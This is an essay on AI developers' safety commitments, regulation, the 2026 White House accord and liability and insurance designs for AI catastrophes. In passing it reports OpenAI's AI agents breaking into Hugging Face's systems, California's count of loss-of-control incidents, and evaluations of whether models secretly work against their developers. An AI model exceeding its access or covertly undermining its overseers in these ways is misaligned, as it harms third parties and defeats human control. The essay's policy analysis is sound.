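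A reaction to rivals fits the policy's wording best, because both of the remaining delay rules depend on what competitors have or do, and neither mentions a law. But Anthropic already knew it had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, which weakens this explanation too.

Lost hope of government action would help to explain why. In the February announcement, Anthropic said it had expected that the highest safeguards would be difficult or impossible for one company to put in place. It had hoped that by the time they were needed, the world would see the danger and governments would help. Its promise had thus relied partly on an expectation that governments would act.

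An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that promising state-level security would cost a developer 100, plus another 300 in lost ground if its rivals have no such duty. The promise is worth 200 to the developer because it makes its models safer and earns trust. If q is the probability that a law will bind all developers in time, the promise has an expected cost of

100 + 300·(1 − q).

With an 80% chance of a law, the expected cost is 160 and the developer makes the promise. If the chance falls to 30%, the expected cost rises to 310 and the developer withdraws it. The developer promises more when it expects regulation, which is the opposite of deferral. For deferral to occur, government would have to cover the developer's cost of 100, for example by guarding the model weights at public expense. This is conceivable at SL5, so the same company could leave the most extreme security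 to government and still want a law to cover everything else.

Karnofsky disputes that lost hope for regulation caused the revision. He wrote that the revision was mostly about correcting design flaws, and was not a response to having just realized that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely", which he did not consider a very recent discovery. But lost hope could still have contributed, because he had been pushing for the revision for about a year, and a large company can take that long to change a policy that no longer fits its expectations. He also wrote that feeding into regulation had been one of the policy's original goals.

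The evidence suggests that rivalry and lost hope of a law both played a part. The two are hard to separate because a law would have helped Anthropic keep its promise mainly by binding its rivals. If those rivals had been equally careful, Anthropic would have needed the law much less.

### Would keeping the promise have been better?

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the revision because they worried that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A company that pauses at great sacrifice also credibly signals that the danger is serious, which might have moved governments to act. It would attract less attention by publishing a report in which it admits high risk but defends a release.

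Karnofsky doubts that a pause would have had this effect. He expects that outsiders would think a company that stops on its own is raising a false alarm, as long as the evidence of danger is ambiguous. Neither view has been tested, because Anthropic never used the pause commitment while it was in force.

The early essay *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* supported policies like Anthropic's partly because they made a pause more likely if protective measures came too slowly. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy largely removed that benefit. The essay also argued that voluntary policies could not replace regulation because some companies would never adopt them, oversight would be inadequate, and the public should demand more safety than developers would volunteer.

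Williams and Freund became more positive on reflection. They had already thought an actual pause unlikely, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would break. They also welcomed the regular risk reports the company now has to publish, which cover some models it uses only internally. They still worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

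Their sharpest criticism was that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for strong regulation. To them, its efforts seemed weaker than that belief called for. The new policy requires Anthropic to report on its advocacy only when it justifies going ahead with a dangerous model partly because rivals' models are dangerous too. The report must explain what the company did to encourage regulation, and the board must approve it. By autumn 2026, Amodei was publicly proposing binding legislation. This answers part of the criticism, although proposing legislation is much easier for a company than implementing the safeguards it no longer promises.

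### OpenAI and Google DeepMind also watch their rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's policy, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

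Fortune (2025) reported that critics attacked this clause. They also objected that OpenAI had made it voluntary to test whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. Making a test voluntary reduces the safety work a company requires of itself, but it does not by itself show that the company held back because it expected government to act.

Google DeepMind took a similar position on rivals in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

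All three companies thus made some safeguards depend on competitors, but their starting points differ. OpenAI starts with strong safeguards and may lower them if a rival is careless. Anthropic used to do the same, but as Williams and Freund explain, it now starts from a lower level and promises more only if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when nobody knows how careful rivals are, because OpenAI's rule would then keep the stronger safeguards in place, while Anthropic's would not require them.

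Existing laws could also lead companies to do only what is legally required. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document, separate from its Preparedness Framework, showing how its practices meet the Californian law and the European code. The company said that the framework would remain the foundation and include practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance plan separate from its voluntary policy. Researchers could look for deferral by checking whether the voluntary parts of these documents shrink as the legal requirements grow.

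### Safety work that needs permission

Some safety measures require rivals to agree, which competition law may prevent. The Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* reported in September 2026 that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

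The legal worry is real. In the lawsuit filed on September 18, chatbot subscribers allege that the companies' leaders in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Whatever the claim's merits, a company's lawyers would probably advise caution about private talks on how fast to train the next model.

Amodei and Altman can both be right, because they were talking about different work. OpenAI needs no waiver to test its own models or stop its own training, and it did stop training two days after the subscribers sued. But a common speed limit requires agreement with its rivals. A developer that asks for permission to negotiate one is deferring to government only if it postpones work it could do alone, such as testing its own models, until the waiver arrives.

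The coordination Amodei proposed also goes further than a waiver. A waiver would only allow companies to agree, so a company that prefers to race could still stay out, whereas legislation could bind that company too. Someone who shares Karnofsky's view of the laggards should therefore expect much less from a waiver than from a law.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company promised four layers of control:

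- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The signatories committed to these steps "regardless of whether this is required of companies", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Taken literally, this commitment rules out waiting for government to act.

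The accord's promise is easier to keep than the one Anthropic dropped, because the accord requires someone to check the controls but doesn't set a level of protection that a model must have before release. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding", according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. Both companies have signed the European Code of Practice, so neither opposes all such commitments.

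The companies may have signed partly to influence future law. The accord says it may make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations as the technology develops, and Trump was considering a 10-member committee to oversee AI safety. In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, firms volunteer just enough to keep citizens from campaigning for a stricter rule. Six companies that agree on audits might hope Congress will require audits and nothing more. If so, the prospect of government action would increase private safety work, but only enough to ease the pressure for a law.

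### Did the companies keep their word?

OpenAI offers the most detailed evidence, and the order of events matters:

- In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- On September 20, OpenAI paused its most advanced training.
- On September 28, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.
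- On September 29, its president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord.
- On November 18, it described new measures to contain its models.

OpenAI's new measures are substantial. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before its release.

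The accord calls for this kind of internal control, but it probably did not cause it. OpenAI attributed the changes to the July incident, and the pause began nine days before the signing. A company that has just lost control of its agents has strong reasons to improve its containment, regardless of what it expects the government to do.

The accord's influence is easier to see in OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators. OpenAI gave four organizations access to its internal models and systems and said this supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps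 in the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyze models during training.

Even here, the accord is only one possible explanation. OpenAI had worked with outside evaluators for years, and it announced the agreements soon after California sued the company, citing 80 incidents that the state said showed a loss of control. The four projects also differ in how much they resemble an audit. Goodfire will publish what it finds, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work looks more like technical help than independent oversight.

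The accord goes further than Anthropic's own policy in one respect. Version 3.4 of the policy guarantees a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and if the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic's overseers can request other reviews. The accord doesn't set these conditions, so Anthropic will need outside assessments of its controls even for less capable models. METR's October assessment of research speed at Anthropic does not establish whether the company is meeting this promise.

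Two months is too short a time to judge the signatories as a group. A company can appoint a board committee in a few weeks, but outsiders won't learn whether the committee matters until an auditor finds a serious problem and fixing it would delay a profitable model.

What happened in the autumn also roughly tests the three explanations for Anthropic's earlier decision. If developers were deferring to government, they should have done less as government action seemed more likely. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training, and OpenAI added safeguards and brought in evaluators. This is evidence against deferral, but it is not decisive, because the July incident and the California lawsuit gave OpenAI other reasons to be careful.

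On November 30, OpenAI moved closer to Amodei's position by calling on the leading developers to agree on capability thresholds and prove that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). The agreement would keep careful companies from losing business to careless ones. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would first prove that they can monitor their systems well enough. OpenAI also said it would rather give up building superintelligence than risk humanity losing control of its future. Anthropic once made a similar promise to stop, and withdrew it before the most expensive requirements came due. OpenAI will also have to decide whether to keep its promise if its models reach a threshold while a rival refuses to wait.

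## Would a liability shield or public backstop weaken AI developers' safety work?

OpenAI's proposal concerns what developers should do before an accident, but their safety spending may also depend on who pays afterward. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused AI companies of wanting the government to free them from paying.

### What had the companies asked for?

On September 15, Bessent told a House committee that the government should not exempt AI laboratories from liability, "which is what they are asking for" (FedScoop). Six days later, he told CNBC that the companies were warning of a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking for a "liability shield". Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, also quotes him as saying that the laboratories "can slow down any time they want to".

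In his essay, published days before the hearing, Amodei made a much narrower request, that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The waiver would be from antitrust law, because some of the coordination he proposed was "legally challenging". It would protect companies from being sued for holding those talks, but anyone harmed by a model could still sue its developer.

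The waiver would still be a kind of liability shield, because customers who overpaid as a result of the talks might lose their claim. But it would not reduce what an accident would cost the developer, so moral hazard theory gives no reason to expect less safety work.

In November, Amodei wrote that AI regulation should not weaken existing liability for harm, and that complying with the regulation should not protect a company from lawsuits. He wrote that companies should pay when they "fail to exercise reasonable care". This is a negligence rule, so Amodei rejected a new shield without asking for strict liability. The blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

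OpenAI's record gives Bessent more support. In April 2026 the company backed an Illinois bill that would limit lawsuits over catastrophic harm (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). The bill covers events that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage, as well as the use of AI to develop biological or similar weapons. To qualify for protection, a developer would have to publish safety and transparency reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

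Those terms would protect a developer that was careless but not reckless. Such a developer could also owe less for causing more harm, such as $900 million for $900 million of property damage but nothing for $1.1 billion.

Bessent was therefore wrong about what Amodei had requested, but right that a leading developer had supported a shield. Other politicians want to increase liability. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make suing developers easier. A developer would be unwise to cut its safety work now because it expects a federal shield.

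### How US law covers a nuclear accident

The nearest precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the nuclear industry owes the public after a reactor accident. Congress passed it because power companies and their suppliers would not build reactors if one accident could ruin them, and insurers would sell only $60 million of coverage. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the law capped total liability at $560 million.

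Congress later replaced the government's money with the industry's own. Today the cover has two layers:

- The operator buys $500 million of private insurance for each site.
- If the damage exceeds $500 million, the operators of all the large commercial reactors share the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a 5% surcharge. No reactor's owner has to pay more than about $25 million a year for it.

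With about 95 reactors in the scheme, the two layers add up to roughly $16.3 billion, which is the most the industry can owe. Japan's government puts the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if damages exceed the cap, but has not set aside money for it. In 2024 it extended the act to 2065.

The operator responsible for an accident pays very little of the public's losses, even when those losses are below the cap. Suppose an accident at a company's only reactor causes $10 billion of harm outside the plant. The insurer pays $500 million, and the owners of 95 reactors, including the one that had the accident, pay $100 million per reactor. The company that caused the accident therefore pays $100 million, or 1% of the harm.

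A company that owns ten reactors could owe about $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant. The second layer therefore gives operators a strong reason to watch one another. But operators owe as much for a well-run reactor as for a badly run one, so an operator cannot reduce its share by being careful.

### Did the cap make reactors less safe?

Economists have mostly estimated how much the liability cap is worth to reactor operators, not whether it made them careless. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy from the cap at about $22 million per reactor per year under the rules Congress adopted in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the subsidy was less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new reactor.

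Whether a precaution is worth buying can depend on which estimate is right. Suppose a precaution costs $5 million a year and halves the chance of an accident that exceeds the cap. On the higher estimate, it would prevent about $11 million a year of harm that operators do not pay for, so it would be well worth buying. On the lower estimate, it would prevent only about $1.2 million, well below its cost. There have been too few reactor accidents to establish which estimate is right.

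A federal district court concluded in the 1970s that the cap tended to encourage irresponsibility. The Supreme Court rejected that conclusion in 1978, in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*. It reasoned that the cap left reactor licensing as strict as before, and that the utility might suffer the largest losses in an accident.

The Three Mile Island accident a year later supported the second point. Claims and legal costs from people outside the plant came to about $71 million. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $1 billion, a loss the cap did not reduce, and the owner nearly went bankrupt.

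Researchers cannot easily separate the liability cap's effect on reactor safety from other influences. The cap has applied to every commercial operator since 1957, so there is no uncapped group to compare them with. Congress raised the maximum shared payment from $5 million to $63 million per reactor in 1988, but any later change in safety would be hard to attribute to that increase. By then the regulator had tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators had been inspecting one another's plants for years. The good record of American reactors since then shows at most that a cap can coexist with safe operation when a regulator licenses every plant and can shut it down.

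That condition does not hold for AI. The United States does not license frontier models, so a similar cap would remove liability where few other controls exist. An AI accident would also usually leave the developer's own equipment intact. If criminals used a model to shut down a power grid, for example, the developer might lose customers, but its data centers would be undamaged.

### When insurance makes companies more careful

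The Price-Anderson scheme also requires operators to buy insurance, and insurers can discourage carelessness as well as pay for the damage it causes. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout asks when insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance but did not fund the research.

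Trout argues that insurance can do the most good where companies already take too little care because they cannot pay for the harm, are racing rivals or are overconfident. Whether it does depends on how hard the insurer works to prevent losses. An insurer can charge riskier customers more, inspect them, refuse to cover them, or make them pay the first part of each loss. It can also fund safety research and lobby for stricter laws.

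The firm worth $2 billion from the earlier worked example shows how much the insurer has to achieve. The firm could cause $10 billion of harm but can lose only $2 billion, so without insurance it spends $69 million on safety and has a 2.5% chance of an accident. Suppose the law makes it insure the whole $10 billion, and let f be the share of any fall in expected losses that the insurer passes on as a lower premium.

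| Share passed on (f) | Safety spending ($ million) | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 | 5% |
| 20% | 69 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 115 | 1% |
| 100% | 150 | 0.5% |

Insurance makes this firm more careful only if f exceeds 20%, which is the firm's assets divided by the harm. If the firm were worth $8 billion, f would have to exceed 80%. With a deductible d, insurance increases care if

d + f·(L − d) > A,

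where L is the harm and A is what the firm could lose without insurance. A deductible of $1 billion lowers the threshold for the $2 billion firm from 20% to about 11%.

An insurer that prices risk only roughly can therefore still improve on the status quo when the possible harm is many times what a company owns. When the company could have paid for the harm itself, the insurer would have to price risk almost perfectly just to avoid making things worse. This fits Trout's conclusion that insurance helps most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the customer, and much less with small risks and faulty products, where buyers already punish carelessness.

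Insurers cannot yet price AI risk well. They have no independent way to verify how a customer uses AI and no typical loss to start from, according to Allen (2026) in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, written for the think tank CSIS. The payouts Allen lists range from 812 Canadian dollars for an error by Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement. More than 60 insurers asked state regulators in 2026 to let them exclude AI from their policies.

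### Could a frontier developer pay?

The largest developers carry most of their own risk today. Allen reports that OpenAI's cover stops at roughly $300 million, and that Anthropic agreed to pay its copyright settlement from its own funds. The biggest companies want to buy billions of dollars of cover, but George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says in the Hindustan Times article *AI runs into its next big obstacle* that it "just doesn’t exist on planet Earth". National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that, before its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

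This lack of cover is a problem for victims, but it keeps the developers' own money at risk. The amount at risk depends on the accident. For scale, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites Hurricane Katrina, which caused about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

Anthropic sought a valuation near $2 trillion in its listing, about sixteen times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. A catastrophe would lower that value because it would destroy many of the profits investors expect. If the value fell by three quarters just as the claims arrived, the remaining $500 billion would still cover a disaster as costly as Katrina, but only 3% of the cost of a pandemic. A frontier developer is therefore judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages, only for the worst accidents.

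Developers may also expect a rescue, and Trout asks whether the industry is already too big to fail. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over ten years, about 80% of which it cannot cancel, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. If the company collapsed, its suppliers could lose more than $400 billion of firm orders, and their lenders would suffer too. A government might also step in to protect customers who cannot switch models quickly, and one that sees AI as a race with China would be reluctant to let a leading laboratory fail.

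These are good reasons to keep the data centers and models running, but much weaker reasons to rescue the shareholders. When the US government bailed out General Motors in 2009, the old shareholders lost almost everything while the factories stayed open. A rival could also take over a failed AI developer's customers, since several companies sell similar models.

Managers who expect the government to rescue their company by repaying its lenders still have their own shares and jobs to lose. The lenders, however, have less reason to check what risks the company is taking, as happened with the guaranteed debts of German public banks. Bessent has refused a liability shield, but he could keep that promise and still rescue a developer later.

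### Making rivals pay

Friedman proposes shared residual liability, under which a developer that causes a catastrophe pays until it has nothing left and the other frontier developers pay the rest. Using up the developer's own money first works like a very large deductible. This is stricter than Price-Anderson, under which the responsible operator pays no more than its peers.

If one of five similar developers caused $500 billion of harm and could pay only $200 billion, each of the other four would owe $75 billion. If such an accident has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, each of the four has an expected cost of $75 million a year. Inspections that halved the chance would save each of them $37.5 million a year, or $150 million in total. If the inspections cost $60 million a year, the four would gain by paying for them together, but none would gain by paying for them alone. Friedman suggests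 that the law could include an antitrust exemption to let them cooperate, which is close to what Amodei asked for in September.

Friedman wants riskier developers to owe a larger share, but the suggested measures of risk (computing power, number of model parameters, and AI revenue) are weak. A developer that doubled its testing would score the same on all three, just as a gas station owner who replaced a rusting tank paid the state fund the same fee as before. Better measures would require inspectors inside the company.

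Friedman also sees a case for not letting the responsible developer fail, for example if it is close to a safety breakthrough or if foreign rivals might acquire its technology. Almost any frontier developer could make both arguments about itself, so such an exception would restore the expectation of rescue that the scheme is designed to remove. Friedman suggests that the developer repay its peers over time, which would help as long as its owners could not escape the debt.

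### An insurer that the developers own

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist propose a mutual insurer, owned by the AI developers it covers, that would pay claims with the developers' own money. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool safety research. The three, who have all worked at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, argue that courts are slow and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers rather than in expert investigations of what went wrong.

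Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* recounts how Benjamin Franklin founded a mutual fire insurer in Philadelphia in 1752, when the city was full of wooden houses, and how it encouraged people to build in brick. A homeowner gets only part of the benefit of building in brick, because a brick house also protects the neighbors. An insurer that covers the whole street gets much more of that benefit, as a post by the research institute LawAI explains.

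The same reasoning applies to safety research. Suppose a project costs $100 million and would reduce expected losses by $40 million at each of five developers. None of them would pay for it alone, but a mutual insurer that covered all five would save $200 million in claims. Trout therefore prefers a single specialized insurer to several competing ones, which might also undercharge for risk to win customers.

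A mutual of five companies, however, cannot spread risk the way a car insurer does, because one catastrophe could use up everything the members had paid in. The mutual would be useful mostly for inspecting its members, but they would have conflicting interests. They would have to show their secrets to an organization that their rivals help run, and they could vote for lax standards if all of them were in a hurry.

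The most reckless developer would also have the least reason to join. Trout therefore wants a law that requires cover for catastrophic risks and bars pure captives, which are insurers owned by the only company they cover. A captive only moves money within the company, and no outsider with money at stake checks the risk. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a similar case for compulsory insurance. An auditor paid by the developer may profit from a favorable report, while an insurer that underestimates the risk has to pay the claims.

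### Public money behind private insurers

Allen mainly worries that a lack of insurance will slow AI adoption. The CSIS proposals include a federal scheme for approving AI systems, public money for catastrophic losses, and federal coordination of data on AI incidents.

The approval scheme is modeled on the SAFETY Act of 2002, under which the Department of Homeland Security approves anti-terrorism products. If an approved product fails in an attack, the seller owes no more than the insurance the department required it to carry. An AI version on the same terms would give a liability shield to developers that pass an inspection. Its effect on safety would depend on how strict the inspection was and how much insurance the government required. If the government required only the $300 million in coverage that OpenAI reportedly has, an approved developer that caused an accident as costly as Hurricane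 Katrina would lose little besides its reputation.

The model for the public money is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, also from 2002. After a large attack, each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its yearly premiums in the covered lines of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses, up to an overall limit. For example, an insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $2 billion in losses would pay $560 million, and the government would pay $1.44 billion. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this coverage, although the government can recover some of its money later through a surcharge on all policyholders.

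A backstop like this would probably weaken safety incentives more in AI than in terrorism, because a developer largely controls how dangerous its model is, while the owner of an office tower can do little to prevent an attack. If the government covers 80% of each additional dollar of loss, the insurer has much less reason to inspect the developer or reward it for safety. In the worked example, f could not be much above 20%, which would leave the $2 billion firm about as careful as if it had no insurance. The government could avoid this by charging each developer for the backstop according to its risk.

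Better data on incidents would not weaken incentives. It would help insurers tell careful customers from careless ones, and so raise f. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published by the research organization GovAI, puts incident data first among eight things that insurers of AI agents need. It also lists catastrophe bonds as an option for the largest losses. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that the bonds could push laboratories toward tougher standards. That would require investors to identify riskier developers and demand higher interest from them.

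| Design | Who pays first | Who pays the rest | What a developer or operator gains by being careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson | The operator's insurer | All operators equally, up to the cap | Mainly keeps its own plant |
| Shared residual liability | The responsible developer, until its money runs out | Other developers, by riskiness | Keeps its own assets |
| Developers' mutual | The mutual, above any deductible | Nobody, unless the law adds a further layer | A lower premium, if the mutual can judge risk |
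| Terrorism-style backstop | The insurer, above any deductible | Mostly the government | A slightly lower premium |

### Which harms would a shield change?

A shield's effect depends on the size of the harm and whether the owners keep their company. The table shows what a careless but not reckless developer would pay, in billions of dollars, if it could raise $500 billion after an accident.

| Harm | No shield | Public pays only what the developer cannot | Liability capped at $16 billion | Immunity on the Illinois terms |
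|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 125 | 125 | 125 | 16 | 0 |
| 16,000 | 500 | 500 | 16 | 0 |

As with the $2 billion firm, a backstop that pays only after the developer has lost everything helps victims without making the developer less careful. Its main danger is political, because a government that has agreed to pay the victims may find it easier to rescue the company too.

A cap or an immunity, by contrast, weakens the incentive for safety most in the middle row, where the developer could have paid in full and liability was working as intended. In the last row, the developer already would not pay for 97% of the harm, so a shield removes only a small part of the full incentive. But it also removes the threat of bankruptcy, which may be the only part of that incentive that influences managers.

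Even without a shield, liability works badly when a dangerous incident happens to do little harm. Amodei noted that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he feared that a more capable swarm could soon cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose an incident costs $10 million but had a 1% chance of costing $100 billion. The developer has imposed an expected loss of about $1 billion on other people but owes them only $10 million. An insurer that learns of the near miss can raise the developer's premium at once, which is one way insurance could make a developer more careful than liability alone.

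No payment can compensate for human extinction, and nobody would be left to collect it. The Common Dreams article argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume someone can pay for the harm afterward. It concludes that only licensing, testing before deployment and the power to halt a project can deal with such a risk.

Compulsory insurance could do part of that job, because a developer could not legally release its model if no insurer would cover it. But the insurer would be judgment-proof too. It can lose no more than its capital, so it has no financial reason to treat a risk of extinction as worse than a risk of its own bankruptcy.
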